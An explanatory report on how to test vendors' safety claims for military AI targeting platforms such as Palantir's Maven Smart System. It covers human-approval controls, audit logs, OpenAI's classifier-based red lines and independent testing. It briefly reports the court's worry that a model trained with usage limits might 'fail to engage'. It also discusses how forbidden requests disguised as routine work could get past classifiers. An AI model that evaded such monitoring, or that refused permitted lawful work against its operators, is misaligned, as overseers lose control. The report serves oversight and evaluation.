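# Verifying the safety claims made for military AI platforms

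## What a military AI platform is and how it comes into use

A military AI platform is software that combines military data, AI models and tools for planning, targeting or command in one product for staff officers and commanders. Armed forces buy these products mainly to shorten the time between collecting information and acting on it. Vendors, the companies that supply the platform or an AI model inside it, usually make safety claims that their product behaves acceptably, stays within set limits or keeps people in charge. Checking such a claim requires knowing what the product consists of and which part the claim is about.

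The best documented example is Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir builds for the Department of Defense (the US defence ministry, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025). It grew out of Project Maven, which the department founded in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and that Palantir stepped in soon afterwards. The two names are easy to confuse because Project Maven still includes other work, such as the models that spot objects in images. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, uses "Maven" in its October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence* to mean this spotting of objects in imagery and video, and its description does not include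 ordering strikes, which Maven Smart System also covers.

The platform reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it later had roughly 80,000, but this is only an extrapolation from Palantir's own statement that the number doubles every six months. NATO also has a version.

### From a sensor feed to an order

Suppose a drone films a military lorry parked beside a road, and the video enters the platform. It is one of many feeds; in 2024 the copy of the platform at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. A computer-vision model, trained to recognise objects in images, picks out the lorry, and a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. This is only a detection, meaning that the software has matched a patch of pixels to a type of vehicle. An analyst still has to confirm or correct the label.

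Somebody then decides that the lorry may be worth striking. Cameron Stanley, the department's Chief Digital and AI Officer, showed this step in a public demonstration, describing it as "left click, right click, left click", according to Truthdig's hostile commentary, *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*. The detection is now a nominated target. Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023), a sales sheet for a product that manages such nominations, describes a board with columns for each stage, including "In Investigation" and "Sent for Approval". Each user sees only the columns their role allows.

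An algorithm then proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could carry out the strike, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. A person picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through the surveillance feeds. Stanley said in March 2026 that this work used to require eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

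What happens after approval depends on the customer. *Special Report*, Rozouvan's article for the defence publisher Janes, describes conversations with Palantir staff in May 2026. One staff member gave the example of the platform sending a message over Link 16, a military data link, straight to an aircraft's fire control computer, so that the pilot need only confirm by releasing the missile. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved the target and passed it on from a phone or tablet. Palantir's UK defence lead told Janes that a human remains in the loop and that the software can adapt to how far a military wants to automate targeting, within legal bounds. A strike may therefore involve two human decisions, approving the target and releasing the weapon, or only one.

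This account comes from demonstrations, company documents and interviews, and a headquarters at war may well follow the steps in a different order. The platform appeals to armies because it could reduce the staff needed for targeting. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that the US 18th Airborne Corps, in exercises in 2023 and 2024, matched the performance of the Iraq war's main targeting cell with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in Iraq. US forces have since used the platform in the 2026 war with Iran.

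### Who supplies which layer

Four layers were at work on that lorry, and different organisations can supply each of them.

| Layer | What it does | Example in Maven Smart System | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | Turns an input into a detection or a text | Object-detection models; the language model Claude | The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency oversaw production of detection models; Anthropic makes Claude |
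| Agent | Connects a model to tools and memory so that it can carry out a task in many steps | Assistants from Maven Agent Studio | Palantir's tools, with another company's model inside |
| Platform | Joins the data, shows the map, holds the target list, controls access, sends the order | Maven Smart System | Palantir |
| Military unit | Sets procedures, checks labels, approves targets, gives orders | A corps targeting cell | The armed force |

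Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were a late addition to the platform. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects language models to Palantir's other software. A former technology chief of the programme told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intent. Other companies' software can also connect to the platform. In a Palantir example from March 2026, an outside AI system produced the detections and Palantir's agents answered questions about them. An officer who reads one of those answers is relying on a detector, a language model and a platform from three different firms.

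This division matters to anyone checking a safety claim. Even if Anthropic showed convincingly that Claude declines a certain kind of request, that would be no evidence about whether Palantir's access controls stop a junior analyst from approving a target. Neither company decides how long an officer looks at the picture before clicking.

### In, on and out of the loop

With a human *in the loop*, a specified action cannot proceed until a person approves it. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody approves or supervises the action once the system is running.

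These phrases describe an action, but people often apply them to a whole product. The claim that "there is a human in the loop" is therefore incomplete unless it names the action. In the example above, the vision model draws its yellow box without human approval, the analyst is in the loop for the label, and a commander is in the loop for the strike.

Settings and procedures also matter as much as engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can fly an entire attack by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage, which puts the operator in the loop.

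The Department of Defense revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg reporters saw the text. Their article on NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, says the doctrine describes today's systems as "human in the loop", meaning that a human *initiates* actions, and expects a move towards systems in which AI initiates them and people monitor. If software flags a lorry and a person later approves the strike, a human is in the loop by the usual definition, but arguably not by the doctrine's. A department official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", but did not specify which decisions are critical.

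### How a platform enters service

Fielding means putting a system into the hands of military users for real work, and it usually happens gradually. Maven Smart System spread through contracts, exercises and a growing list of users before the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered in March 2026 that it become a program of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget. Technical access also takes time because a model has to work on classified networks. Anthropic was the first of the leading AI companies to put its models on them. NATO brought Maven into use through training. *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System*, from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, describes a course for more than 100 people, with one version for general users and another for developers. The course also helped to prepare a 2025 exercise.

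Test, evaluation, verification and validation should accompany all this. Testing gathers data on how a system behaves, and evaluation judges the data against stated criteria. Verification checks that the builders made what the specification asked for. Validation checks that the result does the job its users need done, in the conditions they will meet. On the target board, verification might confirm that only an account with the approver's role can move an entry past "Sent for Approval". Validation would check whether staff who use the board approve the right targets. A product can easily pass verification and fail validation. *Independent* verification is a broader term for the checking of a claim by people whose methods, management and funding depend on neither the vendor nor the office that wants the product fielded.

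US policy currently favours speed. GAO reports that the department counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026. The department's strategy of January 2026 calls for faster adoption and for models free of usage limits that might restrict lawful military applications. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, also orders rapid adoption but asks for testing too, giving defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days to submit standard methods for all four kinds of checking. It defines reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability, but not the terms for the four kinds of checking.

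### The rules and how far they reach

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which replaced a 2012 version in January 2023. NSPM-11 ordered another update within 90 days, a deadline that passed on 3 September 2026. No announcement of a new text seems to have followed, so the 2023 version is the one to work from, though an unpublished replacement may exist.

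Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after somebody has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and both must go through verification, validation and realistic testing, with more testing after changes. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, although the Deputy Secretary can waive this in urgent cases. Semi-autonomous weapons and certain supervised defences against incoming attacks are exempt from this approval. The directive does not generally require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*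 made that point about the 2012 version, and the 2023 version kept the looser standard of human judgment.

The directive probably does not cover standalone software that only recommends. It excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" and leaves the meaning of "weapon system" to the department's dictionary. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mentions cuing targets to operators and prioritising them, which is much of what Maven Smart System does. Those functions fall under the directive when they are built into a missile launcher, but apparently not when they run on a headquarters computer. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials still picture a drone or a munition when they read the directive, and that it ought to cover any software able to select targets and direct force. Just Security finds it unclear how the directive would treat AI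 agents that propose courses of action. A platform that writes directly to an aircraft's fire control computer looks more like part of the weapon than one that prints a list, but the directive does not settle that case.

British policy is wider in scope. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (November 2024), applies to AI across defence, whether or not it is in a weapon, and throughout a system's life. It would therefore cover a British platform that only made recommendations. It also turns the ministry's ethical principles into duties for named senior officers. However, JSP 936 is internal policy, not law.

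Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the treaty to determine whether international law would forbid the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances before they adopt it. Britain has joined, but the United States has not, although its Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of autonomous weapons submitted to senior officials for approval. Lawyers disagree about whether decision-support software counts as a means or method of warfare. States carry out Article 36 reviews themselves and have no duty to publish them, so outsiders can read few of them.

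The European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. If a company also sells the same system for civilian use, the Act applies to that use, and some evidence about the shared parts may become available as a result.

### The dispute over usage limits

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense showed how important one layer of a platform, in this case the AI model, can be. While renegotiating a contract from July 2025, the department demanded the right to "any lawful use" of Claude, and Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that on 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred the company from the department's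 supply chain under two separate laws. Anthropic sued, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A federal judge in California agreed on 27 August and struck down the supply chain risk designation under one law. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its contract terms by training them into the model, so that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". The dissenting judge thought Congress had been worried about sabotage by foreign adversaries and had not meant the law to cover an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions. Anthropic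 asked the full court to rehear the case, and Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In May, the department had signed agreements with other companies to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026) lists eight companies, though other accounts count seven: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

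## Turning a vendor's safety claims into statements that can be tested

A claim is testable if somebody can say in advance what result would show it to be false. Vendors rarely publish safety claims in that form. Their claims mostly fall into five kinds: a person approves important actions, the product blocks forbidden uses, it records everything, its output is reliable, and the vendor monitors how customers use it. A single sentence of marketing often mixes several of these, and evidence for one is rarely evidence for another, since a platform could record everything it does and still choose targets badly.

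### A person approves

Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir in the UK and Europe, gave the best known version of this claim to the BBC in spring 2026, while US forces were using Maven Smart System against Iran. According to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site that carried the BBC's report, he said that "there's always a human in the loop", that this human makes "the ultimate decision", and that this is "the current set-up".

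The addition weakens the claim considerably, because a customer can change a set-up. A few weeks later, Palantir's UK defence lead told Janes that the software can adapt to how far a military wants to automate targeting. Both statements can be true if every customer currently keeps a person in the loop but the software would let them do otherwise. In that case, "always" describes what customers have chosen so far, and Palantir is vouching for their choices. Rozouvan also understood from Palantir staff that some European militaries have gone further than others in connecting sensors to weapons automatically, so the claim may be true for some customers and not others.

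Other vendors' claims leave different gaps. Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) announces a Department of Defense planning programme whose agents work "always under human oversight". It does not explain whether a person approves each step, approves the finished plan or can only observe. Defense Daily reported that Chris Brose of Anduril, presenting the company's Lattice for Mission Autonomy software, spoke of automating a mission "from end-to-end with human supervision". The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I*, published at the US military academy at West Point, calls the same product "human-on-the-loop" but adds that its AI only proposes actions and does not authorise lethal force. If so, a person has to approve each use of force, which is normally called "in the loop".

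Shield AI makes Hivemind, software that flies groups of drones. According to an announcement carried by ASDNews (2026), people "remain in control of strike decisions", but Hivemind also lets drones "sense, decide, and act independently, without human intervention". The two claims are consistent only if "decide" refers to decisions about routes and obstacles, and readers have to guess whether it does.

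The German company Helsing promises on the product page for its *HX-2* strike drone that a human will be "in or on the loop for all critical decisions". These are two different arrangements, and an operator who is only on the loop safeguards a decision by being able to override the drone. Helsing also advertises that the HX-2 can search for, re-identify and engage targets without a signal, which Janes takes to mean that the drone could still attack after losing its link to the operator. The operator could not override it then, so any human decision must come before the link fails. The page does not specify what the operator will have approved by that point. It might be one particular vehicle, as the word "re-identify" suggests, or any vehicle of a certain type within an area.

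Some companies say they comply with the rules. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, wrote in a statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office that his company builds its products to comply with Directive 3000.09. But the directive's standard is "appropriate" human judgment, so a claim of compliance is equally vague. Shield AI also mentions options to limit engagements by time and area, which are easier to test because testers can check whether a drone stays within the limits.

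### Available, enabled and enforced

Palantir's *AI ethics and governance*, a page of the public documentation for its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), advertises "mandatory human oversight mechanisms". A few lines later, it says that opt-out and fallback mechanisms "can be built into applications". The first phrase suggests that customers have no choice, but the second suggests that they have to build the mechanisms themselves. A tester needs to establish which is true of the feature being tested.

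| State | Meaning for an approval step | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The product contains an approval step that the customer can use | Documentation or a demonstration |
| Enabled | The step is on, in this installation, for this action | The installation's settings on a known date |
| Enforced | Nobody in a stated group can take the action without the step | Failed attempts to get round it from every type of account |

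A claim that a control is "enforced" is incomplete unless it specifies whom the control binds. The control may bind an analyst but not the administrator who can switch it off, or the whole armed force but not the vendor.

By this measure, most of the oversight in Palantir's documentation is available. Palantir's *AIP Logic integration with Automate* explains that when a language model proposes a change to the data, the customer can have the software apply it automatically or hold it until a reviewer accepts it. Palantir sensibly advises customers to hold anything consequential or ambiguous, because a wrong proposal could otherwise change operational data at scale, but customers are free to ignore this advice. Agents work in a similar way. According to Palantir's *Tools*, an agent's actions "can be configured to run automatically" or only after the user confirms them. In *How does an Action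 Type Tool work in Palantir AIP?*, a question on Palantir's user forum, a reply to AryanThadani02 adds that with manual confirmation the agent fills in the details and the user accepts or edits them, so the user starts from the agent's answer.

Even when the review step is enabled, the wrong person may do the review. For security reasons, the automation tool shows open proposals for only 24 hours, and only to the user who created the automation. If a headquarters used this tool for target nominations, the officer who built the automation would also check its output. Maven Smart System may well handle approvals differently, for instance through the target board, but a tester would need to see its settings to know.

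According to Palantir's *Checkpoints*, a checkpoint is a prompt that asks users to justify what they are about to do. An administrator can read the justification later, but no second person has to agree before the user goes ahead. Palantir's ethics page makes this easy to misread, because it presents checkpoints as a way to ensure that people "review and sign-off on critical AI-suggested decisions". Palantir's *Configure checkpoints* shows that administrators decide whether a checkpoint exists, what triggers it and who is exempt. They can require users to write a reason or log in again, or they can let users just tick a box or pick one of their five most recent justifications from a menu.

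The documentation is also unclear about whether a checkpoint can guard the step closest to approving a target. The configuration page mentions a checkpoint for submitting an "action", Palantir's term for a defined change to the data. But the list in Palantir's *Checkpoint types*, which consists mostly of downloads, permission changes and software builds, does not include it. The list may be out of date. A buyer could settle this by asking Palantir to show the checkpoint working on the buyer's own installation.

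### Records, reliability and monitoring

Palantir comes closest to an enforced feature in its recording of users' actions. Its *Audit logs* promises "a comprehensive record of every action taken in Foundry", the data platform that AIP works with. *Monitor audit logs* adds that the infrastructure is append-only, meaning it can add entries but not alter old ones, although customers can arrange with Palantir to remove information for legal reasons.

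Palantir documents some exceptions to "every action". It describes the log as a "distilled record" and a compromise between detail and readability. When an organisation exports its logs, the export usually leaves out actions taken solely by service accounts, which are accounts for software, because they are not members of any organisation. If an automated process used such an account, the armed force's auditors might not find its actions in their export. An infrastructure change on 24 and 25 November 2025 may also have left some customers with a gap of about three hours in the new log format. Palantir told them to use the older format for that period.

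Even a complete log could show only that an officer approved a target at 14:02, and perhaps which data the platform loaded beforehand, but not whether the officer looked at that data. A fair test of the recording claim would therefore check only whether an auditor who was not at an exercise can establish from its exported log alone, for every strike order, who nominated the target, which model version labelled it and who approved it. One order that the auditor cannot reconstruct would refute the claim.

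Reliability is the vaguest of the five. Under the heading "Reliable", Palantir lists version control, monitoring, access restrictions, encryption and the ability to return to an earlier model. These could help a customer notice bad output and limit the damage, but none of them measures how often the output is wrong. Claims about weapons are bolder. In its announcement, Shield AI describes Hivemind as executing complex tasks "safely and effectively". Helsing calls the HX-2 "immune" to hostile electronic warfare, which is at least a claim that a tester with a jammer could refute.

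The same industry is much more cautious in its legal documents. Palantir (2022) states in a brochure that its software automatically records all data processing, but the brochure carries a notice that it "shall not create a warranty of any kind". In its January 2026 standard terms for British public-sector cloud customers, Palantir (2026) warrants that the service will substantially match its documentation, which Palantir may update at its sole discretion. Otherwise Palantir supplies it "as-is" and does not promise that the service will run without errors. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* warn that factual statements by its models may be false or misleading and leave the customer to decide where human review is appropriate. Neither set of terms is a military contract, and such disclaimers are ordinary in software, but they show that a buyer who wants a particular error rate has to write it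 into the contract. A usable requirement names the task, the inputs and the kind of mistake. For example, the model must label no more than two in 100 civilian lorries as military in drone video shot in rain from a stated height.

The fifth claim, that the vendor watches how customers use the product, often covers only security. Palantir has a team that looks for signs of intrusion on the customer platforms it hosts, but its monitoring guide tells customers, "Only you can ensure that usage of your platform is appropriate." A company whose model runs inside the platform may see even less. Palantir's *AIP security and privacy* states that staff of outside model providers cannot see prompts or outputs, and that those providers keep nothing. Customers with secrets want these terms, but a model provider bound by them has no requests to read and could hardly promise to notice misuse unless an automatic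 filter reported it. An armed force that wants close oversight by a vendor must therefore give up some privacy from that vendor.

### OpenAI's red lines

A vendor's claim to block forbidden uses means different things depending on who sets the limits. When Palantir demonstrated AIP for defence in 2023, military customers could define what a language model may see and do (AI News, 2023), and the software applied those limits. OpenAI makes the more ambitious claim that it holds armed forces to limits that OpenAI sets.

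OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February and updated on 2 March, names three "red lines". The department may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI says it protects these lines in layers. Its models run only in the cloud, behind safeguards it controls, including classifiers (separate AI models that screen requests or outputs and flag or block forbidden uses). Security-cleared OpenAI staff work with the department, and the contract restates the limits. OpenAI says other AI companies, by contrast, have weakened their technical safeguards and rely mainly on usage policies.

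Cloud-only deployment is the easiest of these layers to check, because an inspector can establish where a model runs. OpenAI argues that keeping the model in the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need the model on the weapon itself. This is a good argument for a drone that has lost its connection. It is weaker for a connected drone, because a model in a data centre could in principle compose the kind of message that Palantir described sending to an aircraft's fire control computer. The red line also forbids *directing* autonomous weapons, which a distant computer can do.

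OpenAI then claims that this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines, partly by running and updating the classifiers. OpenAI is independent in that it does not report to the department's commanders, but it is also their paid supplier and would lose a customer if it found a serious breach. OpenAI would be checking whether the department respects the limits. Whether the classifiers would catch a breach is a separate question about OpenAI's own system, and its account includes no outside check on OpenAI. Its page gives no figures for how many forbidden requests the classifiers miss or how many lawful ones they block, and does not explain who would learn of an alarm. To test the claim, people outside both organisations could write forbidden requests, disguise some as routine work, mix them with legitimate ones and count what gets through.

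OpenAI also describes its cleared staff as "in the loop". It names no action that requires their approval, so the phrase more likely means that they are available and involved.

The contract wording is narrower than OpenAI's red line, a promise that its technology will not be used to direct autonomous weapons. The published clause permits "all lawful purposes" and forbids independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 does not generally require a human in the loop, so the clause may forbid little. The contract also requires testing under the directive, which the department already had to do.

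Repeating existing law in the contract means that OpenAI could terminate the agreement over a breach that it might otherwise have no standing to complain about. OpenAI also says that the contract refers to law and policy as they stood at signing, so later changes would not weaken the limits. This could matter because the White House has since ordered a new version of the directive. In the published extract, however, only the sentence on testing cites a dated version of the directive. The clause on human control has no date, though the full contract may well settle which version applies. Fixing the rules at signing would also keep any weakening that had already happened. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that the department's AI memo of January 2026 apparently dropped the requirement for human judgment over autonomous weapons.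 If that reading is correct, OpenAI signed a month too late to preserve the requirement in department policy, except through the older directive.

The surveillance clause added on 2 March is more specific. It prohibits tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources, but only if the tracking is intentional. A classifier can't determine intention from the request alone. An analyst who asks a model to match phone locations to names might be following a foreign agent or an American protester. The department's assurance that intelligence agencies such as the NSA will not use the service is much easier to test, because an auditor could check the list of accounts.

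### The case for leaving use to the customer

The BBC asked Mosley whether commanders short of time might order officers to treat Maven's output as already approved. He answered that military customers decide who may make which decision, and said, "That's not our role." There is a serious case for this position, although it can easily sound like an evasion.

Governments answer to voters and courts for the use of force, and commanders answer for their orders. A software company that decided which strikes could go ahead would hold military power without that accountability. It would also be in a poor position to judge those strikes. Palantir tells customers that they know enough to spot abnormal behaviour that its own monitoring cannot detect, which must be especially true of a classified operation. Countries also have different laws and rules of engagement, so one fixed approval procedure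 would not suit them all. The appeals court in the Anthropic case was worried about this kind of limit, one that a vendor can enforce against an armed force.

Cloud software companies already divide security duties with their customers. Under Palantir's *Shared security responsibility model*, Palantir secures the underlying service, while the customer is responsible for the applications it builds, the permissions it grants and monitoring those applications.

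This argument about who should decide is convincing, but it also limits what a vendor can claim. If the customer controls whether a person approves each strike, only the customer can promise that one always will. Vendors still influence the decision because they choose the default settings, design the screen and determine what an agent fills in before the officer sees it. *As Palantir's Role in Government Grows*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, goes further and urges Palantir to audit how customers use its tools and to end contracts when it detects misuse. The human rights policy it quotes emphasizes earlier steps, such as building in privacy and security and vetting risks before Palantir takes on a customer.

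A customer who carries the responsibility also needs the means to check the product, and Palantir's standard British terms offer few. Palantir accepts no liability for actions the customer takes based on the service. The customer may not run penetration tests (simulated attacks) without permission, and has no right to audit or inspect Palantir unless the law requires it. Once a year it can ask for security certificates and an auditor's report, but these would be little help in checking whether the right lorry appears on the target board. A defence ministry can negotiate better terms, and contract files released under freedom of information law sometimes show whether it did.

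### One claim rewritten

Suppose an armed force wants to test "a human is always in the loop" for strikes on parked vehicles, like the lorry followed through Maven Smart System earlier. The claim might become:

> In this version of the platform, with its settings as of the test date, no strike order against a ground target leaves the platform until an officer on the commander's written list has approved that target. The officer uses their own account, and neither nominated the target nor built the automation that proposed it. Before approving, the officer has at least two minutes to review the original video and its recording time, the model's label, one source that does not depend on the model, and any known civilian sites nearby. This holds throughout a 12-hour shift at up to ten targets an hour, including when the network fails. Testers try 1,000 times to send an order without approval,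 and none of the attempts succeeds. They also mix 100 wrong targets in with real ones, and the officers reject at least 90 of them. The claim is refuted if a single unapproved order is sent or if the officers miss more than ten of the wrong targets.

The numbers are only illustrations. The armed force should choose its own before the test, so that nobody can adjust the pass mark to fit the result.

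The statement covers only one action, sending the order. The analyst's label and the pilot's release of the missile would each need a separate statement. The pilot's would probably be quite different, since a pilot who receives a target over a data link may have much less information and only seconds to use it.

The wording about the officer prevents a vendor from counting it as human approval when a user ticks a box to justify their own action, or when the person who wrote an automation reviews its proposals. The list of information rules out approval based only on a language model's summary, because the officer would have no way to notice that the summary was wrong.

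Two minutes is a long time by the standards of the current debate. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for urgent defence. Five seconds might prevent a reflex click, but it is hardly enough to study a video. Striking a parked lorry usually allows more time for a decision than intercepting a missile, so it makes sense to set the minimum separately for each kind of action. Even a generous minimum does not by itself ensure a careful review, because a tired officer can wait for the timer to run out and then approve without looking.

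The planted errors address that problem. People tend to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, which is known as automation bias, and a log of approvals does not show whether an officer checked carefully. The statement also specifies the length of the shift and the number of targets because, as Helsing itself reports, how well a person scrutinises AI depends strongly on mental workload, fatigue, the design of the screen and how reliable the AI seems. A result from a rested officer reviewing three targets in a quiet room would not support a claim about the eleventh hour of a shift.

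The statement no longer includes "always", since no number of successful trials can prove it. Different people would also be responsible for the two pass marks. Palantir could reasonably vouch for the 1,000 blocked attempts, as long as nobody changed the settings. But it does not train the officers or set their hours, so it could reasonably refuse to vouch for the 90 rejected errors, and the commander would have to answer for those instead.

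## Choosing who does the checking and what they may see

Someone has to make the 1,000 attempts to send an unapproved order and choose the 100 wrong targets. Palantir's engineers could probably do both fastest because they know the product, but Palantir would lose business if the platform failed. The headquarters that asked for the platform may not want bad news either. A pass therefore means more from a checker with no stake in the result. It also means more if the checker attacked the installation that officers use, because a tester learns much more that way than by watching a demonstration.

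### Independence of method, management and money

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification and validation, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence.

Checkers have technical independence if they did not help build the product. They work out for themselves what it should do and how it could fail, and they use their own tools, or at least test the tools they share with the developer. If the testers of a lorry detector borrowed their images from the company that trained it, some of those images might have been in the training data, which would make the detector look better than it is.

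Managerial independence means that a separate organisation decides what to test, how and when, and can report its findings without permission from the developer or the programme's managers. Financial independence means that somebody outside the development organisation controls the budget for checking, so the developer can't end an awkward test by spending the money on something else.

In most software projects, the developer has the most to lose from a bad test result. With a military platform, the office that wants it fielded also has a stake, so checkers who are independent of Palantir but answer to that office are only partly independent. Independence also doesn't guarantee competence. A fully independent team that has never watched a targeting cell at work may spend a month testing the wrong thing.

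### Who could do it

| Checker | Independence | Skill | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | None, or technical only if a separate team does the testing | Knows its own product best | Everything in its own layer, often little of the customer's use |
| Hired contractor | Depends on the contract and on its other customers | Often high | Whatever the contract grants |
| Programme office | Separate from the vendor, but wants the product to succeed | Knows the military need, may lean on the vendor for technical questions | Broad, within the contract |
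| Operational testers | Strong, if outside the programme's chain of command and budget | Good at realistic trials, uneven on AI | The whole system with real users, seldom the inside of the model |
| Government AI institute | Separate from the programme, but may need the vendor's cooperation | Good at testing models, less so at warfare | Models, rarely a unit's settings or secret data |
| Auditor | Usually the strongest | Good with records and management, seldom tests software | Legal powers over government files |

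The United States divides military testing into developmental testing, which compares a system with its specifications, and operational testing, which has ordinary military users operate it under conditions as close as possible to real use. The Defense Science Board's *Test and Evaluation* (2024), a report by the Department of Defense's outside advisers, matches developmental testing to verification and operational testing to validation. The army, navy and air force have their own test teams. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees them, approves test plans for the largest programmes and reports the results. Its director answers to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, so a programme manager can't suppress an unwelcome finding.

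The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, is one government institute that tests models. In July 2026 it launched a platform that grades them in selected areas on data that only the institute holds (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*), so vendors cannot train their models on the answers. But a good grade there would be weak evidence of how the same model performs inside Maven Smart System, where the officer using it may be tired and the connection bad.

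Auditors mostly examine whether an organisation did what it should have done. The department's inspector general, for example, looked at how the office that leads the department's AI work governs and buys AI. An evaluation like that might find that nobody tested a lorry detector, but it would not measure how often the detector is wrong.

No checker in the table is good at everything, so it makes sense to divide the work. For the claim about strike orders, Palantir could run all 1,000 attempts and hand over the raw results. Operational testers could then repeat a sample that Palantir did not choose and add their own attacks. They should keep the 100 wrong targets to themselves, because a vendor that knew them could tune the product to catch them.

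### Outsiders against insiders

In 2025, just after the department's AI office awarded contracts to four AI companies, Heidy Khlaaf argued for outside assessment. Khlaaf is a safety engineer and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. In comments to DefenseScoop, which the institute republished, she argued that proper testing takes much longer than the awards had allowed. Judging by the public results, she thought the companies' models would probably miss the usual thresholds for critical military work. An independent assessment of a company's claims, she said, "has always been an existing core requirement of military and safety-critical systems".

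Khlaaf's most persuasive example was Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which began praising Hitler after the company changed its standing instructions. A vendor can change a model's behaviour after testing without retraining it, so the vendor's word that the model still behaves as before is weak evidence. Khlaaf accepted that some experimental contracts may need no independent assessment. She went too far when she said that such an assessment "guarantees" that nobody has compromised any part of a system, because outsiders, like vendors, test only a sample of situations and can miss things.

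The case for having vendors do the checking begins with their expertise. Companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, according to Stanford research cited in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Their engineers know which failures have already occurred, can look inside the model and can fix a fault the same day. The Defense Science Board wants testing to continue throughout development, training and operations, which would be hard in practice without the people who write the software.

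This is a good argument for letting vendors do a lot of the testing and letting outsiders use the results, but not for letting a vendor decide what counts as a pass. It also does not address the problem with Grok, where the people who best understood the model were the ones who changed it.

### Scale AI as tester and seller

Hiring a specialist company seems to offer a vendor's skill without a vendor's stake in the result. The department tried it in February 2024, when its AI office gave Scale AI a one-year contract to design tests for large language models. Under the plan described in DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon's path for testing and evaluating* (2024), people from the department would help write questions and good answers, and several layers of reviewers would check them. The testers would keep this material from the models so that none could have learned the answers.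 Each model's results would go into a short document on where the model works well and where it starts to fail.

The plan was sensible because military experts have to define a good answer for tasks such as summarising a battle. Two summaries can differ in wording and both be acceptable, whereas a detector's label for a lorry is either right or wrong.

The difficulty was that Scale AI was designing tests for models from companies it worked with. DefenseScoop listed Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among Scale's partners. In its announcement, Scale called itself the leading test partner for frontier AI companies and said it would build the military tests into its own testing platform.

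Scale AI has since become a large seller to the Pentagon too. It leads Thunderforge, the planning programme that uses agents "under human oversight". Gokmen (2026), in *Pentagon awards $500M contract to Meta-backed Scale AI*, reports that Scale won a $500 million deal in May 2026 to analyse data and support decisions, up from $100 million the previous September. The customer was the same AI office that had hired Scale to design the tests. Meta, which makes language models itself, bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

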